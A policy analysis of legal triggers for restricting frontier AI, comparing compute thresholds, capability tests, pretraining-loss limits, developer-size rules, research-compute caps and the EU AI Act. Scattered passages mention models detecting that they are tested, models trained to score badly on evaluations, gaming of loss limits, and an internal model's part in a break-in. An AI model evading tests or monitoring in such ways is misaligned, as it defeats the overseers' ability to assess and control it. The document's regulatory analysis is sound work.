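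OpenAI's capability trigger led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but not to a ban. The company's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra together led it to slow down. It stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

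The Michael Dukakis Institute points out that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and did the assessment itself. A legal ban would have to give at least the final assessment to someone who does not profit from the model's release.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A capability level is still only a proxy for harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore distinguish a third kind of threshold, based directly on the likelihood and severity of harm, and give each kind its own function.

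| Threshold | Example of what it might state | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than 10^26 FLOP | An early filter for scrutiny and precautions, such as better security |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | The main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause |
| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by more than a set amount | A basis for choosing the capability level, and one consideration in decisions |

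Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use this way. They would instead decide how much risk is tolerable, model how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too great.

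Suppose, for illustration, that a government will accept an extra 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a biological attack because of AI, and that five groups attempt one each year. A model would then be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points. If fifty groups try, the limit falls to 0.002 points. An unchanged model could therefore be legal one year and illegal the next. Effects that small would be practically impossible to measure in a trial with volunteers, so the regulator would have to rely on expert judgement to turn the risk threshold into a stated level of ability.

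Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely it was to do so. A ban written without calculating that likelihood could forbid useful models whose dangers other defences would have contained.

On this view the three thresholds complement one another, and Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided". Their position is reasonable when the law imposes a series of duties and can use a different fact to trigger each one. A ban on training, however, has to settle which training runs it covers before there is any model to test.

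### Replies to the objection that tests come too late

Supporters of capability triggers have three replies to this problem, and each gives something up.

One is to test the model during training, using the copies, called checkpoints, that developers save as training proceeds. Even before a checkpoint can answer questions usefully, testers can measure its perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text, on scientific and technical writing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests this as an early indication of growing ability, but concedes that benchmarks might not be informative before fine-tuning, so testers could fine-tune each checkpoint first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, so doing this ten times would add less than 10%. That figure does not account for the long reinforcement learning runs that now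 follow pretraining, which can add abilities that a lightly tuned checkpoint would not show.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a developer can detect a dangerous ability before release and slow down. But the ability already existed when the tests found it. Lawmakers who rely on checkpoints therefore accept that some models will cross the line, and aim to stop them soon afterwards. That requires the developer to keep the unfinished model secure, and somebody to have the authority to halt an expensive run. Testing also carries risks. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

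Forecasting is the only reply that could prevent the training altogether. A developer would train a series of smaller models, measure the dangerous ability at each size and extend the curve to the planned run. If the curve crossed the stated level, the run would be illegal. This position is hard to reconcile with Hooker's criticism of compute limits. If researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, they also cannot predict whether a planned model will cross a capability level. Her evidence does allow for forecasts of some abilities, such as coding, and for forecasts slightly beyond the sizes already trained, but policy usually needs long extrapolations, which researchers do worst. Any such forecast also depends partly on planned compute, so the developer's operation count would still be evidence even if the statute never mentioned it.

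The remaining option is to allow training and ban use or release. The dangerous model will then exist, and how much that matters depends on the danger. If customers might use a model to attack computer networks, restricting access can remove much of the risk, as OpenAI tried to do by giving Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. The danger that a model will escape control, however, begins on the developer's own computers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, accordingly describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

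A ban on use has one advantage for a tool-only law, because whether a model is an agent depends partly on how people deploy it. Under such a ban, a company could keep a powerful general model as long as a person approved each of its important actions. But the company could turn this lawful tool into a forbidden agent by changing a few settings, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

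## The case for other triggers: training loss, developer size and research activity

Compute limits go out of date as training methods improve, and most capability tests happen too late to prevent the training. Some people would rather measure how well the raw model predicts text, how big its developer is, or how much of the developer's computing goes into making AI more capable. Much of this discussion is about "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI work until safety catches up, and a measure that works for pacing may not work for a ban.

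### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving as they want.

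Pretraining loss describes only the base model. Testers run the model on text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the recorded probabilities. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

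Heim and Koessler defend compute as a trigger because it predicts training loss, which in turn predicts ability. A loss limit relies only on the second prediction. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its model could fall below a compute limit but would still be on the same side of a loss limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

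### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training a good predictor on a very large dataset, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. On this view, surprising new abilities appear chiefly when loss falls, whether people or AI systems did the research that lowered it. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that by then today's methods of auditing models will work less well and models will detect more often that they are being tested.

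He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

This gives the limit a condition for ending, which is hard to specify for a ban on large training runs. But the condition isn't fully worked out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to resume.

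Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, joined at February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one, so a loss limit that would have looked remote in 2025 could soon start to restrict developers.

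The exact multiple is uncertain because the steep part of the line is based on only a few models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

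The acceleration doesn't show up in other measures, which matters more for a legal trigger. Techkoll describes two indices that each summarise a model's general capability in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own, and neither has a matching break in 2026. METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the company introduced its reasoning models in that period. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted almost all of that progress.

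### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can shift it by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

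The figures that oaoage reproduces for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The score comes from a capability index called AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have outlawed GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, a smaller effect.

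Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on training loss would not prevent. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used a linear regression to predict each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

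If this carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that it does. His models come from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training, and if the law blocked improvements to one stage, they would presumably put more money and talent into the other. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile for people who want time to improve monitoring. But a ban has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system at all, and halving the pace would only delay it.

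Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Combining measures would cover models like o3, but it brings back the difficulties of capability tests, and a law would have to specify which measure prevails when they conflict. No test of a single model could establish how far AI is speeding up research, because that depends on a company's whole operation.

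### Comparing and gaming the numbers

Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable, partly because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have lower loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one developer's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,300, the loss per token is 0.69, which would put that model in the range that worries Pachocki.

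Dividing the total by the number of characters, which is the same for everyone, solves this problem. OpenAI staff told critics that such an adjustment was not hard, and Ivanov made one in his analysis. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly that it is unfair to make a rival explain why a common rule needs correcting.

Differences in the test text are harder to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and oaoage explains that outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Testing on code may also favor recent models, which developers train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that this made little difference to his result, because three mixtures of web pages, code and other text produced similar rankings of models, although the rankings from individual datasets were less similar. A regulator could supply one shared set of texts, but it would have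 to keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. It would therefore need to run the test itself on each company's base model.

Companies could still manipulate their loss on a shared test. They normally want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit they would want a capable model with a high reported loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its average loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

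Any auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect subtler versions. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. But a developer might have innocent reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to change how it splits text, so nobody could easily tell whether it was gaming the limit. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could sabotage its score on a given dataset, but thinks the loss of a base model is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

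Even if companies comply honestly, the limit leaves a problem that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company barred from training a better base model can still discover better ways to train one. These unused methods could leak, or a rival could steal them, and if the limit ended, the company could catch up very quickly. Lorica also mentions this risk. Larsen and colleagues observe that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good.

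They conclude that a loss limit would be helpful but worse than other ways of slowing down. They expect that serious attempts to game the limit would probably come to light, and that companies could then amend the standard. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted unused research progress. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, whereas Pachocki does not say who would judge it. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. That AI could then most likely build still smarter systems despite the limit. This possibility is the most damaging objection to using loss as the trigger for a ban on superintelligence, because a limit set today might already be too late. Loss would also give no warning, since it stays flat when the gains come from reinforcement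 learning.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) bases the legal trigger on the developer's size. The law would apply to a company whose annual spending on AI research and development, for example, exceeds a set amount. It would then regulate how the company runs its business as well as the models it sells.

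Company-wide duties suit dangers that don't belong to any one model. Weak security exposes every model a company owns, along with its research secrets. A company may use a system internally for months, retraining it or connecting it to new tools several times. If the law applies to each model separately, someone has to decide after each change whether the result is a new model. Company-wide duties avoid that question, and they apply during research and internal use, before any release. Bank supervisors similarly look at the whole institution, because one bad loan rarely brings down a bank.

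Spending is also easy to establish, because companies already keep audited accounts and developers know in advance roughly what they will spend. Small firms and universities stay outside the law without having to count operations or run tests. Revenue is even easier to look up, and some state laws use it, but it's a worse guide to frontier research. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors has no revenue if it has no product, and a large retailer can have high revenue while buying all its AI from others.

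A trigger like this can't by itself support a ban on a kind of system, because it identifies who the law covers but not what they are forbidden to build. If a statute barred companies that spend more than a billion dollars a year on AI research from developing superintelligence, a court would still need a test for superintelligence, and the dispute between compute and capability would return. The legislature could avoid this by forbidding the spending itself, but a billion dollars can pay for either protein-folding software or an autonomous hacker, and a tool-only law is supposed to distinguish between the two.

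The trigger would also exempt small developers from the ban. Such an exemption is sensible for paperwork requirements, because the burden then falls on firms that can afford it. But a ban rests on the claim that nobody should build the system, and if that is right, a small developer's system is just as dangerous. Exempting small firms makes sense only while they cannot build it. Ball's own criticism of compute thresholds, that smaller companies soon match today's abilities at lower cost, also counts against a permanent exemption.

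An entity trigger fits a licensing system better. A large developer would have to admit inspectors, secure its models and get approval before starting certain projects. The agency would then apply a separate test to each project. Inspectors already inside the company would at least know what it was planning.

### Limiting research activity

A proposal that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026 would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. AI companies use their chips to serve customers, train new models, run experiments on better methods and do safety work. Under the proposal, a company could keep its chips and use the rest of its compute for other things.

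Limiting the compute used for capabilities research slows the search for better methods, which limits on finished models don't restrict. Stein-Perlman argues that any restriction on the models a company trains lets algorithmic progress accumulate, and that pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole that progress. He prefers limits on compute. Auditors can also observe chips more easily than ideas, because chips are large and expensive. Larsen and colleagues concede that reallocating compute also creates an overhang, because a company could switch its chips back to capabilities research and progress would then spike.

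A trigger based on research activity depends on how capabilities work is defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the listed activities must slow AI progress substantially. It must still do so when companies relabel their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts must also largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

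They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements and leave no dispute about what counts. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss capabilities research. They treat activities that need little computation as negligible. If the categories prove too hard to judge, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

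The assumption about small computations is weak, because an insight that makes training twice as efficient may come from a researcher with a notebook and a few small experiments. Testing the insight at scale takes many chips, so the limit would still slow progress, but by an uncertain amount. AI agents are also a problem, because an agent that writes code for the next model uses the same chips as one that writes billing software. An auditor would have to read their instructions to tell them apart.

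Some of the necessary records exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that companies could publish, along with the amount of AI research done by AI and the quality of oversight of AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Reporting an allocation is easier than enforcing a limit on it, because a company that faces no penalty has little reason to relabel its experiments.

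A limit on the share of chips used for capabilities research also lets the total grow. A company that devotes 20% of its chips to this research and then doubles its stock of chips doubles the research while obeying the rule. A legislature could cap the absolute amount, but research would still continue, more slowly, towards the system the law forbids. Only a limit of zero would amount to a ban, and it would also halt much research unrelated to superintelligence.

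### Which of these could become law

The ratings below compare the alternatives on the six criteria for triggers. They are rough judgements about how each alternative would work in a statute.

| Criterion | Pretraining loss | Developer size | Share of compute for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the danger | Medium for base models; low where reinforcement learning matters | Low | Low for any one system; medium for the pace of progress |
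| Certainty | High if the law fixes the text and the method | High | Low to medium, since people must classify the work |
| Cost of checking | Medium to high; needs the base model and expert auditors | Low | High; needs continuous access to company records |
| Timing | Forecast before training, measured during it | Known before training | Planned beforehand, checked throughout |
| Resistance to evasion | Low to medium | Medium; firms could split up or use contractors | Low to medium; firms could relabel work |
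| Ease of updating | Easy to change the number, harder to replace the text | Easy | Easy to change the share, harder to revise the categories |

Pachocki's and Kaplan's proposals are both voluntary. Pachocki wants an industry standard, and OpenAI staff stressed that he wasn't making a specific proposal. A law based on his idea would be fairly simple to write. It could forbid further pretraining once a model's loss per character on an agency's text fell below a stated figure. Developers could monitor the loss during a run and stop in time, which they can't do with an ability that appears only after post-training. But the agency would first have to find the training runs. It can infer a large run from chips and electricity but can't observe a model's loss from outside, so it would probably need a compute threshold to decide whom to test.

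Entity-based regulation is proposed as legislation, and a legislature could enact it with familiar tools. Limits on research activity could be set by legislation or by voluntary commitments, and Westover and Sheffield mention both. A criminal ban would be a poor way to enforce them, because a researcher could face prison over whether an experiment counted as safety work, and honest experts differ on that question. A licensing agency could instead correct the classification and reduce the company's allowance for the following quarter.

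## The case for combining compute limits with capability tests

Heim and Koessler, among others, propose that regulators use both compute limits and capability tests, because compute is known early and capability tests measure danger more directly. But a combined trigger can be very broad or very narrow, depending on how the statute joins the two, and some ways of joining them suit a ban better than others.

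### Ways to join the two parts

The simplest combined triggers ban a model for meeting either condition or only for meeting both. An "either" law bans every model above the compute limit and every model with the forbidden ability, whatever its size. A "both" law bans only models that exceed the limit and have the ability, so it covers fewer models than a compute limit or a capability test would alone. A small change of wording can turn one into the other. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, California's SB 1047 began with an "either" definition and ended with a "both" definition, although by then its second condition was cost rather than capability.

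A filter uses compute to decide which models developers must test, and the test results to decide which models the law bans. It bans the same models as a "both" law with the same compute threshold, since a model still has to be large and dangerous to be banned. But a filter requires developers to test every model above the threshold, which shows what the large models can do. The legislature can also set the threshold much lower than it would set an outright limit, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to run the tests.

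A rebuttable presumption treats high compute as proof of dangerous ability until the developer shows otherwise. It therefore bans a large model that nobody has tested, whereas a law requiring both high compute and a test showing dangerous ability would allow it.

A default ban forbids training runs above a compute limit until a regulator accepts a safety case. It resembles a presumption that a model has a dangerous ability, which the developer can rebut only by showing that the model lacks it. But in a safety case, the developer can admit that the model has the ability and argue that its own precautions will contain the danger.

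American chemicals law works somewhat like a default ban. According to *Legal Considerations*, the Toxic Substances Control Act prohibits manufacturing a "new chemical substance", meaning one that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, without a licence. A similar AI law would stop restricting models as regulators came to understand them. But every AI model is new in this sense, so the law would still need a compute limit or a regulator's judgement to identify which new models matter.

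### Four models under five triggers

The table below uses four hypothetical models to show how much a law's wording matters. The "either" and "both" laws combine a limit of 10^26 FLOP with a capability test, and the filter requires tests for models above 10^25 FLOP. In this example, the tests are accurate, and a "dangerous" model is one with the ability the law forbids.

| Model | 10^26 limit | Capability trigger | Either | Both | Filter at 10^25 |
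|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 2 × 10^26, harmless on every test | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Tested, then allowed |
| Large, 2 × 10^26, dangerous | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Tested, then banned |
| Medium, 4 × 10^25, dangerous | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Tested, then banned |
| Small, 3 × 10^24, distilled, dangerous | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Never tested, so allowed |

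If the aim is to ban only the three dangerous models, the compute limit classifies one of the four models correctly. "Both" classifies two correctly, "either" and the filter three each, and the capability trigger all four.

The capability trigger's good results in the table depend partly on the assumption that somebody tests every model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations would cost about 2 million dollars, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. Without a compute limit to filter models, a regulator would have to find and test all such models. Under an "either" law, the regulator would face the same difficulty below the compute limit, so in practice it might well miss the small model too.

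The table also leaves out timing. Under the capability trigger or the filter, the large dangerous model would usually exist before anyone banned it. The case of the large harmless model is less clear than it looks, because a real regulator would know only that the model had passed the tests, and banning it would have been right if the tests had missed a dangerous capability.

Small distilled models are the most serious problem for a compute filter. The compute used to train such a model greatly understates what it can do, and because the model falls below the filter, no one is legally required to test it. Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP would catch it, but dozens of models had already passed that figure by mid-2025, and the next developer could distil into an even smaller model.

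The law could instead look at where the small model came from. In the EU, a smaller version of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Adding the original model's compute to the small model's total, as Aguirre proposes, would bring the small model above the filter. This works when one company makes both models, but a company that secretly trains on a rival model's answers has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

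### The EU's presumption and its back door

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed combined trigger now in force. It covers models that meet either of two conditions, presumes that one condition is met based on compute, and lets regulators cover models that the presumption misses.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, says that compute is one relevant approximation of capability and that a model's full abilities may become clear only once people are using it.

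Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins, so they can notify it before the model exists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, propose that the duty to notify begin when a developer commits resources to pretraining.

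Along with the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The guidelines require the developer to provide the evidence, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. It can submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of those results based on how performance has grown with scale. Forecasts matter for a ban on training because they let developers contest the presumption before a run, though the forecasts may be too unreliable to rebut it.

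Under the guidelines, a developer can't avoid the classification by citing its precautions, since the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the arguments are accepted, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The recital also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The last two are useful criteria for a tool-only law because neither can be inferred from training compute.

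Designation could therefore cover the small distilled model, but only after somebody notices it, and the developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. That delay is tolerable for a duty to assess risks, but it defeats the purpose of a ban on training, because the model already exists and its developer had no way to know that it was forbidden. Designation is more useful for banning release or continued use.

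The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities would also need to change before a legislature could use it for a ban, because a ban would have to name a fixed ability. The current definition covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and under the guidelines, that level is not fixed. A moving level keeps regulators' attention on the frontier. But suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a year later several rivals have overtaken it. Its developer could then argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, even though it is no safer than before.

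The Act leaves the measurement of high-impact capabilities to later rules. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes one way to do it. The method combines scores from several existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, into a single number, with weights based on a statistical analysis of how models' scores vary together. The regulator then compares this number with that of a reference model, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o in the paper's worked example. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks needs no further testing, which saves money. The benchmarks and the threshold would be updated every six months.

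Tests this cheap could act as a second filter alongside compute. An agency could run them on any model the public can use. They would detect a small distilled model with strong general abilities, but might miss a model with one narrow, dangerous skill. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological ability.

### The EU rules in late 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to enforce developers' duties under the Act, but the Act still lets a developer train and sell a model above 10^25 FLOP.

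The Act has therefore given regulators some practice in sorting models but none in refusing them, and they have few staff even for sorting. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That is roughly one person for each of the 30 or so models that MIRI estimates are above 10^25. With so few people, the Commission needs some kind of filter and needs developers to produce most of the evidence.

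The Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new statute. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the figure within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls for one from experts and EU governments. The Commission appears not to have made any amendment since. Bertuzzi also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that an internal document from the start of the year had lowered the Commission's priority for work on the criteria for designating models.

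An outdated compute threshold does limited harm when it only creates a presumption, as in the EU, because developers of ordinary models can contest the presumption and the rest face duties they can meet. If 10^25 FLOP had been the limit in a ban, the delay in updating it would have left tens of ordinary models illegal.

Designation may become more important as attention shifts to what models do inside companies. The scientific panel that can raise alerts held a special meeting on October 9, which the European Commission says was about incidents in which developers lost control of models and AI that improves itself. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they never release, using the example of the Hugging Face break-in, in which an internal research model played the largest confirmed part. The Commission's guidelines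 partly support this view, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells.

### Who has to prove what

Tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, and whether a model is legal then depends on who has the burden of proof. The burden matters little when the results are clear.

| Form | Who must show what | If the evidence on ability is unclear |
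|---|---|---|
| Either | The regulator shows high compute or the ability | Banned above the limit, allowed below it |
| Both | The regulator shows high compute and the ability | Allowed |
| Filter | The developer runs the tests; the regulator shows the ability from the results | Allowed, unless the statute reverses the burden |
| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator shows high compute; the developer shows that the ability is absent | Banned |
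| Default ban | The regulator shows high compute; the developer shows that the system is safe enough | Banned |

Suppose 100 models exceed the compute limit, 10 of them dangerous and 90 harmless, and tests establish which are which for 70% of each group. The tests are inconclusive for the other 30 models, 3 dangerous and 27 harmless. All 30 are legal if the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, and all 30 are banned if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

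Neither result is very serious under a reporting law. Under a ban, putting the burden of proof on developers blocks 27 useful systems, while putting it on the regulator permits 3 that could do great damage. Putting it on developers is the better choice if a dangerous model would do more than nine times as much harm as a harmless one does good. The break-even point is the same as for blocking a single run with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because each unclear case carries that chance. Someone who thinks the danger is extinction will readily put the burden on developers. For a danger such as better phishing emails, a nine-to-one ratio is hard to reach, and the burden should probably stay with the regulator.

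Another reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best out of the model. A developer facing a ban wants low scores, so weak testing helps it if the regulator has to prove that the model has the ability. If the developer has to prove that the ability is absent, the regulator can reject any result that doesn't come with evidence of a serious attempt to elicit it.

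But it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, and harder still before the model exists. If no forecast could satisfy the regulator, a presumption or a default ban would work as a flat compute limit, even if companies were entitled to a hearing. Overcoming it would be a formality if a few benchmark scores were enough. The standard of proof therefore matters as much as who bears the burden. The EU's "manifestly" standard is fairly demanding, but a company that fails to meet it only has to keep assessing and reducing risks.

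A ban also needs a rule for what a company may do while its dispute with the regulator is unresolved. Under the EU's rule, the company's duties continue during the dispute, which takes some staff time. The equivalent rule in a ban would stop the company from starting training until it wins, so a slow regulator could leave very expensive chips idle. Letting training go ahead would be worse, because the run might finish before the decision.

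Prosecutors in a criminal trial normally have to prove every element of the offence. If the offence is building a system with a forbidden ability, they have to prove to a jury that the system has that ability. A default ban avoids this by making it an offence to train above the compute limit without permission. Prosecutors then have to prove only the amount of compute and the lack of a permit. Arguments about what the system could do are made earlier, to an agency with technical staff.

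### Whether a combination keeps the faults of its parts

Critics can reply that a law using both measures is complicated and still seems to have the flaws of each. Compute is only loosely related to danger, and tests miss some capabilities and come late.

The objection is partly right about errors, because combining the two measures reduces one kind of error below what either achieves alone but increases the other. Suppose a compute limit misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 40% of harmless ones, while a capability test misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%. If their mistakes are independent, a law that bans models caught by either measure misses only 6% of dangerous models (30% of 20%) but bans 46% of harmless ones. A law that requires both measures to catch a model bans only 4% of harmless models but misses 44% of dangerous ones. A legislature that cares much more about one kind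 of error can therefore gain from a combination.

The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A developer that secretly distils a strong model into a small one to stay under the compute limit may also train it to do badly on the tests. In the worst case, every dangerous model that passes the tests is also under the limit, and the "either" law misses 20% of dangerous models, the same share as the test alone.

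Combinations also differ in how much certainty they preserve. Under a filter or a presumption, a company planning a run of 10^23 FLOP knows that the law will not cover its model. Under an "either" law, it cannot be sure, because a small model might turn out to have the forbidden ability. The EU's power of designation creates a milder form of the same uncertainty. A small company can accept that risk under a reporting law, but under a ban it might have to test its models anyway, which takes away much of the benefit of having a compute limit.

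The EU's experience gives some support to the objection that a combined trigger is complex. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and refine the criteria, so that each can make up for weaknesses in the other. This helps only if the Commission makes those changes, and by late 2026 the threshold appeared to be unchanged and work on the criteria had become a lower priority.

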